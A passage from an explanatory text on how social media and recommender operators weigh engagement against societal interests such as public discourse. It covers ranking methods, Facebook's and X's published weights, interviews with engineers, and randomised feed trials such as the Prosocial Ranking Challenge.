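Each threshold implies an exchange rate. A has 0.10 more engagement than B and 0.40 less discourse value. At λ = 0.20 these differences cancel out, because 0.80 × 0.10 equals 0.20 × 0.40. An operator that chooses this value treats a point of discourse value as worth a quarter of a point of engagement.

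A weighted sum rests on the moral view that enough of one good can make up for any loss of the other. At λ = 0.25, a post with no discourse value still ranks above C if its engagement exceeds 0.90. This trade-off is reasonable when both goods are ordinary, such as how entertaining and how informative a post is. It is much less reasonable when the post incites violence against a minority, because amusing other readers, however many, does not compensate the victims.

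An operator that only adjusts weights will also miss some of the possible rankings. For example, no value of λ produces the order C, A, B, even though it offers more discourse than B, C, A and more engagement than C, B, A. Operators may not want that order, since it puts the mocking post second.

### Setting a minimum

The operator can instead set a minimum for the other interest and maximise engagement within it. If it requires a discourse score of at least 0.50, three of the six orders qualify. The order B, C, A has the most engagement of the three, so the operator shows that one and loses about 4.5% of its attention-weighted engagement.

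The rule causes this loss of engagement, so an operator that keeps the rule must believe that raising discourse from 0.41 to 0.52 is worth at least that much engagement. The loss alone doesn't show whether the rule is worth having. It also doesn't show that the rule has failed, since a minimum that didn't reduce engagement would usually be one that the engagement ranking already met.

A small increase in the minimum can sharply increase the engagement lost. A minimum of 0.52 still loses 4.5%, but a minimum of 0.53 rules out the order B, C, A and loses 8.0%. Longer lists have more possible orders, so the jumps are usually smaller, but it is still worth calculating the loss for several minimums before choosing one.

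The loss of engagement also depends on the position discount. If attention fell evenly down the list at the rate in the Reddit experiment by Chan and colleagues, the same rule would reduce engagement by only about 0.6%, but it would also improve discourse less, from 0.49 to just over 0.50. All these figures are predictions, which only a live trial can check.

Setting a minimum assumes that people are owed enough of something, and that the operator may pursue its own goals once they have it. The minimum could apply to each person or to the average across people. Suppose the operator shows half its readers B, A, C and the other half B, C, A. The average discourse score is then exactly 0.50, and the loss of engagement falls to 3.3%. This is sensible if the aim is a healthier public debate overall, but if every reader is entitled to a decent list, half of them don't get one. Averaging would clearly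 be wrong for moderators, because one person's quiet shift does nothing for a colleague who has spent eight hours watching violence.

Burke and colleagues describe a simulated shop that uses a minimum the other way round, recommending the most profitable items among those with a high enough predicted customer rating. When the shop requires a predicted rating above 4.9, it has too few items to choose from and earns little. When it accepts anything above 3.0, customers reject many of the recommendations. Profit peaks at a threshold of 4.5. A recommender that pursues a societal goal with too little regard for what people want can also undermine that goal, since an explainer about the hospital only informs people who open it.

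### Putting one goal strictly first

Under strict priority, the operator ranks by one goal and uses the other only to break ties. With discourse first, the order is C, B, A. With engagement first, it is A, B, C, and the discourse scores have almost no effect because predictions are almost never exactly tied.

On this moral view, no amount of the lesser good justifies any loss of the greater one. Many people think about basic rights this way, but it is extreme when applied to a score. A post with a discourse score of 0.51 would rank above one with 0.50, even if ten times as many people wanted to read the lower-scoring one.

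Strict priority is more sensible with broad categories. If the operator treats any post below 0.30 as harmful and the rest as acceptable, B and C rank by engagement and A goes last, however popular it becomes. The minimum also gives the order B, C, A, but it could let A move up if the posts around it scored high enough to keep the average above 0.50.

X does something similar. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, if a post's predicted unwelcome reactions outweigh the welcome ones, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero. These posts rank below every post with a better balance but keep their order among themselves.

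### Re-ordering afterwards

The last method corrects the engagement ranking after it is finished. For example, the operator might bar any post with a discourse score below 0.30 from first place. A and B then swap, which gives B, A, C and reduces engagement by 2.2%.

This keeps the engagement ranking by default and changes it only where someone has written a rule against part of it, so each correction has to be justified by the other interest. The method is cheap and easy to reverse, which probably explains much of its appeal to companies. But it can only rearrange posts already selected for engagement.

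Re-ordering is the natural choice for properties of the whole list rather than of single posts, such as variety. X runs a variety step on roughly the top 150 posts, with a setting from 0 to 1 that balances score against similarity. The setting is currently 0.65, and a higher value would give more weight to score.

X combines several methods. A weighted sum produces the scores, the low band works like strict priority, and later steps re-order the list. Separate filters remove some posts. X added one of these filters to comply with Brazilian law during the country's 2026 elections. Other operators can mix methods too, and should choose them according to what is at stake. They should use a ban or a minimum to prevent serious harm to particular people, and a weighted sum for gains and losses that people would willingly trade in their own lives, such as a slightly duller feed for a slightly more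 useful one.

### Conflicts among the four interests

So far only engagement has stood in the way of public discourse. The four societal interests also get in one another's way.

| Change | Helps | Can harm | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a larger model to find abuse | Marginalised communities | Ecology | Send it only the posts that a small model finds doubtful |
| Ranking angry posts lower | Public discourse | Marginalised communities | Check what happens to posts about racism before launch |
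| Sending more posts to human reviewers | Public discourse | Moderators | Limit violent posts per shift |
| Promoting local musicians, so that fans travel less to concerts | Ecology | Musicians from elsewhere | Apply the rule to concert listings only |
| Combining deliveries into fewer trips | Ecology | Couriers paid per trip | Pay for time |

Large language models can be good at rating the values that posts express. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how strongly posts expressed each of 19 values, such as caring or tradition, on a scale from 0 to 6. They compared its ratings with those of human annotators on 4,562 posts. The model's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a typical annotator's ratings differed from the other annotators' average by 1.07.

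But such a model has to process every post. Suppose a platform receives 500 million posts a day and a large model uses 0.3 watt-hours on each. The model would use about 55 million kWh a year, producing roughly 26,000 tonnes of emissions at the world average carbon intensity. That is a lot of electricity, but less than a tenth of what autoplay used in the earlier example. If a small model could handle nine in ten posts by itself, the large model's emissions would fall to about 2,600 tonnes. An operator that cites the climate as a reason not to look for abuse should therefore first explain why it keeps autoplay on.

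The conflict over anger is harder to resolve. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which members of minority groups called out racism, sometimes by repeating the words used against them, and platforms mistook their posts for hate speech. A better model might distinguish these posts from hate speech, but it would not settle whether a justified, furious post belongs at the top of a feed. Deliberative and critical theorists disagree about that even when they read the post correctly.

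Goals can compete for a team's time even when they don't conflict. One engineer interviewed by Yan and colleagues had to treat job seekers equally in one region and make sure that advertisers in several regions followed their local rules. The two goals were compatible, but the team did not have time to do everything and had to rank the tasks. An operator can therefore neglect an interest without deciding that it matters less.

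### Whether the interests share a scale

A weighted sum requires terms that can be meaningfully added, but the natural units here are grams of CO₂e, pounds per hour, shares of exposure and distances between distributions. The usual solution is to convert each measure to a scale from 0 to 1.

This allows the two scores to be added, but the result still depends on how discourse value is scored. Suppose the operator has set λ at 0.25, so that B comes first. Its engineers then install a scoring model with a narrower spread, which rates the posts' discourse value at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 instead of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The posts still rank in the same order on discourse value, but the feed reverts to A, B, C. Public discourse now has less influence on the feed, although nobody at the company thinks it matters less. Someone therefore has to recheck the weight whenever the measure changes.

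Money could also serve as a common scale. It works tolerably for pay, and governments put prices on carbon, but it works badly for public discourse and marginalised communities. One could ask people what they would pay to avoid abuse or to have a better-informed electorate, but the rich can offer more than the poor, and the groups with the most to lose from abuse are often poorer.

An operator's choice of ranking reveals less about its values than defenders of weights might assume. They can argue that every ranking gives up some of one good for another, so the operator must have an exchange rate even if it hasn't examined it. This argument has some merit, but an operator that prefers the order B, A, C to every other shows only that, if it uses a weighted sum at all, it values a point of discourse at between 0.25 and 0.375 points of engagement. People also choose sensibly between careers in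 medicine and music without believing that a single quantity measures both.

The implied rates are still useful for checking consistency. If a company's video app gives up five times as much engagement as its news app for the same improvement in discourse, the company should be able to explain why.

Burke and colleagues describe a method that needs no common scale at the start. The operator shows experts the full results of two versions of a recommender, with every measure listed separately, and asks which version is better overall. After many such comparisons, a model can learn how the experts weigh the measures. Comparing two concrete results is easier than choosing a number for λ, but the learned weights then depend on who the experts are. Kiva's employees agreed on indicators for their loan recommender but couldn't combine them into a verdict, so some panels may judge too inconsistently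 for a model to learn from.

### When an interest has no measure

An operator that leaves an interest out of its calculations until it has better data is giving that interest a weight of zero, though few people at the company will realise they have made that decision.

An operator often needs less information than it thinks. Suppose no model can score post B for discourse. At λ = 0.25, B belongs above A if its discourse value is higher than 0.40, and an editor who has read both posts can probably tell within a minute whether it is. Similarly, before spending a year developing a measure of how a ranking affects musicians' careers, a streaming service can work out how large the effect would have to be to change its decision.

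If even a rough estimate is impossible, a company can adopt a rule about its conduct instead of a score. It can limit how many violent videos a moderator reviews per shift without knowing how much harm one more would do, and it can refuse to recommend posts that attack a persecuted minority without knowing which users belong to that minority. Such rules are crude, but they are better than a precise-looking number that measures something else, because any number given a weight will affect what the feed shows, even if the number is meaningless.

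### The weights Facebook and X chose

Facebook designed its 2018 ranking formula to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions". In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) list the points the formula assigned. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

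A report carried by the television station KVIA explains that "significant" meant at least five different words or symbols, or a photo or video in some cases. It also describes where the numbers came from. Facebook analysed experiments in which some people's posts received extra likes or extra comments, and used them to predict how many more posts people would write in response. (The accounts differ on replies to event invitations, which earned 15 points according to KVIA and up to 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz.)

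The weights were based on evidence about how to get people to post more, but insults can do that as well as compliments.

Facebook expected this change to reduce the time people spent on the platform, and it did. In return, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. "Engagement" covers several measures, so a company can trade one for another and describe the result as a sacrifice for society.

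The weights also affected what people wrote. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. That is the party's own estimate, and it had a reason to blame Facebook. But if it is even roughly right, calculations like the one about the hospital are too simple, because they treat the supply of posts as fixed, when a ranking that rewards post A will soon lead people to write more posts like it.

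Facebook's staff proposed corrections, including removing a boost for posts that the system expected people to keep commenting on and resharing as they spread. Early tests on health and civic information reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed the boost for those subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other content. According to her memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing it but added: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI was Facebook's interaction score.

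This comes close to giving engagement strict priority, since Facebook would accept the correction only if it barely reduced engagement. But Facebook was willing to make the change for health and civic posts, and in a few countries such as Ethiopia and Myanmar. It evidently could treat some harms as more than tie-breakers when it considered them serious enough.

Facebook later revised some of the points. Emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017 (Merril and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*). *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that they were worth between 0 and 2 points by September 2020.

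X's weights are easier to follow because the company publishes them. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised in January 2026 to release the feed's code every four weeks, as reported in PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* (2026). Mick has read the latest release, from early December:

| | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
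| Likes needed to offset one "not interested" | 86 | 79 |
| Copied links needed to offset one "not interested" | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The last two rows assume equal predicted probabilities. A published weight indicates priorities only in comparison with the other weights, so the 29% increase in the penalty for "not interested" doesn't by itself show that the company took complaints more seriously. The penalty became more important relative to copying a link but less important relative to a like, because the weight on likes grew even faster.

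None of the predictions in X's formula measures any of the four societal interests, but some newer rules come closer. X now labels posts that seem to be fishing for replies, shares or clicks, and its documentation describes removing the points such posts would earn from those actions. Mick could not confirm that the removal is active, because the final switch is not in the public code. Another rule, which X has built but left switched off, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it attracts more than 7 reposts per 100 likes, or unusually many link clicks. X calls this "negativity".

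Weights are also only half of the formula. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, argues that a model trained on likes and replies learns to favour populist and insulting posts without anyone instructing it to, because they provoke quick reactions. If so, outsiders could not tell from the weights what the feed promotes, even if X published every weight accurately.

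### How engineers decide

Chief executives rarely set a recommender's weights themselves. In 2022, Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 engineers and researchers from seven large technology companies about how they handle fairness in the recommenders they build. Each company served more than a billion customers a year.

All 11 spent at most a tenth of their time on fairness and more than half on building and checking models. Most were neutral about whether they should have more time for fairness. One said improving "important" metrics had more impact from the organisation's point of view. Another said the harm caused by their former platform was not bad enough to justify more effort.

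They also lacked definitions. Where the law set a goal, such as not discriminating between job applicants by race, they had no standard way of reaching it. Elsewhere they had to work out the goal as well. They usually began with measures based on intuition and had invented more than five new ones by the end of a typical project. Half had trouble reusing their colleagues' earlier measures because nobody had documented them properly. When the interests of two groups conflicted, there was no established procedure for choosing between them.

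All the companies had a team responsible for fairness, but it usually joined after the model was running with real users. Its members came from fields such as psychology and communication, and the engineers did not always understand their terms. Sometimes its advice concerned an outdated version of the system. Most of the engineers could decide whether to follow the advice. If the team asked them to remove one feature from the data, they normally did so, but a request that meant a lot of work led to "another broader discussion".

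Their relations with the legal team were much better. The lawyers joined at the start, explained the risks and gave clear instructions. One engineer said, "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no'."

Eleven interviewees can't represent a whole industry, and the researchers found some of them through their own contacts. They interviewed only technical staff, so the fairness teams could not give their side. The interviews took place in 2022 and did not cover ecology or workers' pay. Those interests may well fare worse than fairness, which at least had a team at every company in the study.

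The contrast with the lawyers suggests that a minimum is more likely to survive in a large company than a weight. An engineer can tell whether a list meets a minimum, but a weight can be renegotiated whenever a target looks out of reach. The form of the rule is probably only part of the explanation, since engineers also obey lawyers because breaking the law is expensive. Without someone who has the authority to stop a launch, a minimum for public discourse would end up in another broader discussion.

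### Letting users set the weights

An operator could also let its users set λ. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a version of this for X, using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The theory arranges 19 values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as caring for others and personal achievement, on opposite sides.

Each user gives every value a weight from −1 to 1. The system multiplies these weights by GPT-4o's ratings of a post and adds up the results. A post that strongly expresses caring scores 6 for someone who has set that weight to 1, and −6 for someone who has set it to −1. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues considered a strict ranking, in which higher values would always take precedence, but preferred weights because Schwartz holds that people's behaviour reflects trade-offs among all their values.

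An experiment with 141 Americans first tested whether people could tell when their feed had been re-ranked to reflect their values. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about their values and then compared two versions of their own feed. One put posts expressing a value they held strongly at the top, and the other kept X's order. Participants identified the re-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

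In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider later recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed several. Changing more than a few made little further difference. Some participants with all 19 sliders found the choice overwhelming, while others complained about being limited to a few.

The 47 people who could move every slider produced feeds whose order was almost unrelated to X's. The average correlation was 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts about the welfare of others gained more prominence than posts about personal success. Like the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, this result suggests that an engagement ranking is a poor guide to what people would choose on reflection.

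Recognising a feed, however, doesn't show that people would enjoy it after a month or bother to set the sliders outside a paid study. The operator also has to choose default settings for people who never touch the sliders. Some users will choose badly for themselves. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that can infer that someone has an eating disorder should still show them the dieting videos they have asked for.

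A more basic problem for societal interests is that GPT-4o rates what a post expresses rather than the post's effects. One of Schwartz's values is the preservation of nature. A user who turns that slider up will see more posts praising forests, possibly including an advertisement-like video from a distant resort, but the slider does nothing about emissions. Similarly, a feed full of posts about equality can come entirely from creators who already have large audiences.

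User-set weights therefore work best inside limits that protect other people. In the hospital example, the operator could keep its minimum of 0.50 and let each reader choose among the three orders that meet it. A reader who likes the nurse's anger could put B first, and one who wants the facts could put C first. Nobody could put A first, because it also affects people other than the reader who enjoys it.

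## Testing what another ranking costs in engagement

If the operator in the hospital example puts the nurse's column first and the mocking post last, a formula predicts that engagement will fall by 4.5%. Real readers might close the app, or they might stay longer because the feed annoys them less. The operator has to run a trial to find out.

### How to run a trial

Researchers have to assign people to rankings at random. If people could choose, those who picked a calmer feed would probably have been calmer to begin with. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the ranking.

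A platform can run the trial as an A/B test on millions of people and measure anything it logs. Outside researchers can use a browser extension, a program that volunteers install. When a volunteer opens a feed, the extension intercepts the posts before they appear, sends them to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order. This works without the platform's cooperation, but it does not work in phone apps, and many people won't let strangers read their feeds.

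Researchers should also publish a list of the outcomes they will compare before they see any results. A team that measures ten unrelated outcomes, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, has about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result even if the ranking changes nothing. If the team can choose afterwards which outcomes to report, it will often be able to present a chance result as an effect of the ranking.

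The trial also has to run for longer than users take to adjust to a new ranking, which is about three months according to industry experience cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Their own trial is larger and longer than earlier ones of its kind. It followed 9,386 American adults on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. Researchers entered ranking ideas in a competition, and expert judges helped select three. The team added two more that use software from Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded them.

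Most of the rankings promote bridging content, meaning content valued by people on both sides of a social or political divide, or qualities that might make content bridging:

- **Uprank Bridging** moves posts and comments up if software detects qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moves insults, threats and moral outrage down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaces some political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
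- **Diverse Approval** replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
- **Add News** inserts reports from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

Everyone kept the normal ranking for at least two weeks so that the researchers could record their usual behaviour, and the control group kept it after that. The server delayed every feed equally, including the control group's, so slower loading could not explain the results. Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the election and just before the inauguration in January.

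On average, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Part of this measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's voters from 0 to 100. Participants rated their own side about 40 points higher than the other, and the new rankings narrowed this gap by 1.5 points. That is a small change, although the gap among Americans has grown by only about 0.6 points a year. The result for the whole measure is significant at the 5% level, but the 1.5-point change alone only at the 10% level. About half of the improvement came from people feeling cooler towards their own side, which is probably not what most people want bridging to do.

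Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes (7%) on Facebook and 0.20 minutes (11%) on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (11%) on X. Stray and colleagues describe the effects on engagement as small. They are small in minutes, but participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3.0 on X, and few executives would consider a 7% loss small. Total time on the three platforms fell by about 2%, which was not significant at the 5% level.

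Participants also reported somewhat worse experiences. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was "bad for the world". The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They also found no effect on news knowledge, even from adding news.

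The results varied between rankings (bold figures are significant at the 5% level):

| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
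| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

An operator choosing from this table would probably start with the ranking that promotes constructive posts and demotes toxic ones. It reduced polarisation about as much as adding news did, without clearly worsening people's experience. But it may be no better than promoting constructive posts alone, because the difference between those two rankings in the trial could be due to chance.

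### Dropouts, phones and pooled results

Almost half of the 17,095 people who installed the extension removed it within a week, and the researchers excluded them. Nobody's feed had changed by then, so the new rankings cannot have caused the removals, which makes the exclusion less of a concern.

The missing survey answers are more worrying, because only 3,739 people completed the last survey. People with new rankings and people in the control group answered the later surveys at almost the same rate. The results could still be biased if, for example, angry people dropped out under the new rankings and bored people dropped out under the normal one. The researchers found no sign that people's characteristics at the start predicted dropping out differently in the two groups.

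The participants were also unusual. The researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find enough who used social media on a computer at least 30% of the time and would install the extension. About 62% leaned towards the Democrats. Stray and colleagues argue that changing the ranking everywhere might reduce polarisation more, since the participants' phone feeds stayed the same. The extension also recorded time only on the computer, so if someone switched from Facebook's website to its app, that time counted as lost.

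The researchers had planned to pool the results for the five rankings, which makes small effects easier to detect. However, no operator can deploy an average of five rankings, and the average hides that one of them reduced time on X while the others raised it.

The pooled figures for time are also oddly close to the combined figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankings, matching them to within 0.001 minutes. A simple average of all five rankings would be −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The likely cause is the statistical method, which compares people on the same date who are the same number of days past their start date. The control group's start date was set to match the two earliest rankings, so the three later ones may have had no suitable comparison group in the pooled calculation. Until the researchers explain the match, it is safer to treat the headline changes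 in time as results for the two Jigsaw-based rankings.

The rise on X is harder to interpret because the trial changed all three platforms at once. Stray and colleagues take it as evidence that some platforms are not on the Pareto frontier, meaning they could do better for both society and business. But people who found Facebook duller may have moved to X. Facebook use hardly fell among participants who had not used X before the rankings changed, which fits this explanation. If the extra minutes came from Facebook, X probably would not gain them by changing only its own ranking. A trial that changed one platform at a time would settle the question.

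### Moving only hostile posts

The Challenge built on the browser-extension method of Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports a ten-day trial on X in the summer of 2024 that left the feed unchanged for the first three days. The trial targeted a narrow set of posts, unlike Meta's 2020 election experiments, which changed people's engagement but not their attitudes, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

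A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, dislike of the other party and opposition to working with it. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The extension moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment, with 727 people, and added more of them in the other, with 529 people. Each experiment had its own control group.

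People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Seeing fewer also made people less angry and sad while reading, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants noticed no change in their experience of X.

Piccardi and colleagues found a 2.1-point change in warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues call their own 1.5-point effect in the Challenge similar, but they measured the gap between feelings towards the two parties. Their change in feelings towards the other party was not significant by itself.

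The evidence on engagement is less clear. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. They also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, which would explain why moving them had little effect on engagement. But a non-significant result doesn't rule out a real loss. People with the calmer feed liked 4.15% of posts and reposted 0.46%, compared with 4.96% and 0.74% in the control group, and these differences would matter to a platform if they were real.

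The version published in *Science* in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, apparently did find some reduction in engagement. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, people whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they engaged slightly more often with the posts they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. An operator that moves hostile posts down should therefore expect people to use the platform less, though the drop may be small.

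Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) reports that the researchers have published the tool's code, so other teams can check this. Making feeds more diverse may reduce engagement less. In a two-month trial on the social network Bluesky, more diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic content and had modest effects on individual engagement, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before (Northwestern University, 2026). Bluesky's users lean left, so the result may not hold on a platform where people on the left and right meet more often.

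### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

Facebook tested a similar change, ranking posts lower if a model predicted that users would call them "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be called this, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times report based partly on internal documents.

The first version reduced the number of visits, which executives watched closely. The team then tried a version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

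The loss of use therefore depended on how strongly the company applied the change, so an operator should test several strengths. If Facebook had tested only one version, it could have concluded that civility drives people away (from the strong version) or has no effect on use (from the weak one). Facebook chose a version with no measured loss of use, but an operator willing to accept some loss for the sake of public discourse would have considered the versions in between.

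Roose and colleagues do not report how much the first version reduced visits or how long the test ran, so outsiders can't judge whether the loss was reasonable. A spokesman told them that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

After the 2020 election, Facebook also temporarily gave more weight to its quality scores for news publishers. Large mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep the new weighting, although they did not know how it would affect the time people spent on Facebook. An executive replied that the change had always been temporary.

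### What people say they want

Losing engagement worries an operator less if people dislike what they were engaging with. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each participant designed a feed for an imaginary person. The participants valued accuracy and diversity but also made room for entertaining posts that suited that person.

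Participants found the feeds they had made more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and their feeds contained more reliable sources. This is useful evidence of what people approve of, but little evidence of what they would use, because nobody had to keep using the feed they had made. Kim and colleagues also deliberately left out people whose behaviour already matched their stated preferences. The study can suggest what to put in a new ranking, but a live trial would still have to measure any loss of engagement.

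Operators also need to look at which kind of engagement falls, because a like usually means approval, while a reply may start a fight. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study that compared the values of 715 American X users with those of the posts they engaged with. 404 Media reports that replies made up only 6.8% of their interactions but were where users' own values clearly diverged from those of the posts.

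In August 2026, X gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like. Under that weighting, a ranking that led to fewer arguments could look like a failure even if people liked more posts. Researchers running a trial should therefore separately report likes, replies, visits and time spent, and ask people whether they are glad they saw the posts they were shown.

### When a short-term loss pays

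A ranking can reduce use today and still leave the operator with more use next year, if fewer people quit. Facebook found something like this with notifications, which raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. After its 2018 ranking change, people spent less time on Facebook, but the number of daily users mostly improved. Neither case proves that better posts keep people coming back, because the first involved notifications rather than posts, and the 2018 formula also rewarded angry comments.

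Suppose a platform keeps 95% of its users each month. A new ranking reduces each user's time by 3% but raises monthly retention to 95.5%. Compared with the old ranking, total time changes as follows:

| Months after the change | Users left, old ranking | Users left, new ranking | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.5% | −2.5% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 87.1% | −1.5% |
| 6 | 73.5% | 75.9% | +0.1% |
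| 12 | 54.0% | 57.5% | +3.3% |

A company that ended the trial after three months would see only a loss. Monthly use would catch up in the sixth month, and after about a year the gains would have made up for the time lost earlier. The numbers are invented, and retention could just as easily fall. If it fell to 94.5%, a 3% loss of time would grow to about 9% within a year.

Detecting such small differences takes many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in retention after one month, the platform would need about 28,000 users in each group. After six months it would need about 5,400, because the difference has grown by then. The Challenge had about 1,400 people per new ranking, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size. Piccardi and colleagues asked their participants to use X every day. This makes sense for studying attitudes, but it means their trial could not test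 whether a calmer feed makes people visit less often.

Platforms have enough users to measure retention properly. They can keep a small random group on the old ranking for a year after launching a new one, and compare how many people in each group are still active. This takes few resources and doesn't delay the launch. It would also help settle arguments inside companies, where people who favour a healthier feed often promise long-term benefits that nobody has measured.

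### Creators, networks and workers

Trials that randomise individual users can't measure how creators would respond if everyone got the new ranking. If a platform tests a ranking on 1% of its users and a mocking post loses 30% of its audience among them, the post's author loses only 0.3% of the total audience and has no reason to write differently. The Polish party that blamed Facebook for its own negative posts was responding to a formula that applied to everyone.

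Stray and colleagues expect that journalists and politicians would write more constructively if platforms adopted such rankings. They also expect people who become less polarised to share posts that are less polarising, which would spread the benefit to others. In a blog post about the trial, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team calls the effects of a ranking change "permanent, and potentially compounding".

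This goes beyond the evidence. The last survey took place three to four months after the rankings changed, and the researchers did not test whether the effect grew. Creators might also learn to fake whatever the software rewards. For example, political campaigns might invent personal stories if these move posts up.

To test such effects, an operator can randomise places or communities instead of people. It might change the ranking in 20 of 40 cities and then compare what local newspapers and politicians post. The results would be less precise, because chance matters more with only 40 units to compare. Such a trial would probably fail to detect a change in polarisation as small as 0.03 standard deviations. It would also miss some of the effect on creators with a national audience, who would still write for readers in the other 20 cities.

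Tests of courier pay on a delivery platform need the same approach, because couriers in a city compete for the same orders. If a new dispatch system moves £1 an hour from each courier in the control group to a courier in the test group, the test group will earn £2 an hour more than the control group, although average pay has not changed. The platform could instead switch whole cities between the old and new systems in random weeks and compare pay per logged-in hour.

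A shop can test a greener ranking reasonably well by randomising individual customers, since one person's choice of kettle hardly affects another's. Trip.com's trial of flight labels used random assignment. The shop should measure profit as well as clicks, because a customer who quickly finds a suitable kettle may click less and still buy. It also needs a large sample to detect a change in emissions, since a few customers who buy refrigerators can affect the total more than thousands who buy tea towels.

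## Telling end users what was weighed

Facebook's staff knew how many objectionable posts each version of the "bad for the world" ranking left in the feed and how it affected visits. Users had no way of knowing that the company had chosen between these versions until the New York Times reported it.

An operator can tell its users several things about a ranking:

- An **item explanation** tells them why one item appeared, for example because they follow the band.
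- A **system description** tells them how the ranking works in general, such as which actions it predicts and which of them count most.
- A **priority statement** tells them which interests the operator chose to serve and who bears the cost. A music service might write that it recommends local bands more often than listeners' habits would suggest, and that famous singers lose about 2% of their plays as a result.

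Platforms mostly publish item explanations and system descriptions. These would be enough if a ranking served only the person looking at it. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, express this as a condition. If r(u, i) is user u's rating of item i and f(u, i) is the item's ranking score, then for any two items i and j,

if r(u, i) ≥ r(u, j), then f(u, i) ≥ f(u, j)

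A recommender that considers only the user's preferences never ranks an item below one that the user likes less. Once the operator counts anyone else's interests, it can. Suppose a listener would rate song B slightly above song A, but A comes first because its label has accepted a lower royalty. The explanation "Because you listen to folk" is true of both songs, so it doesn't explain their order.

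### What Articles 27 and 38 require

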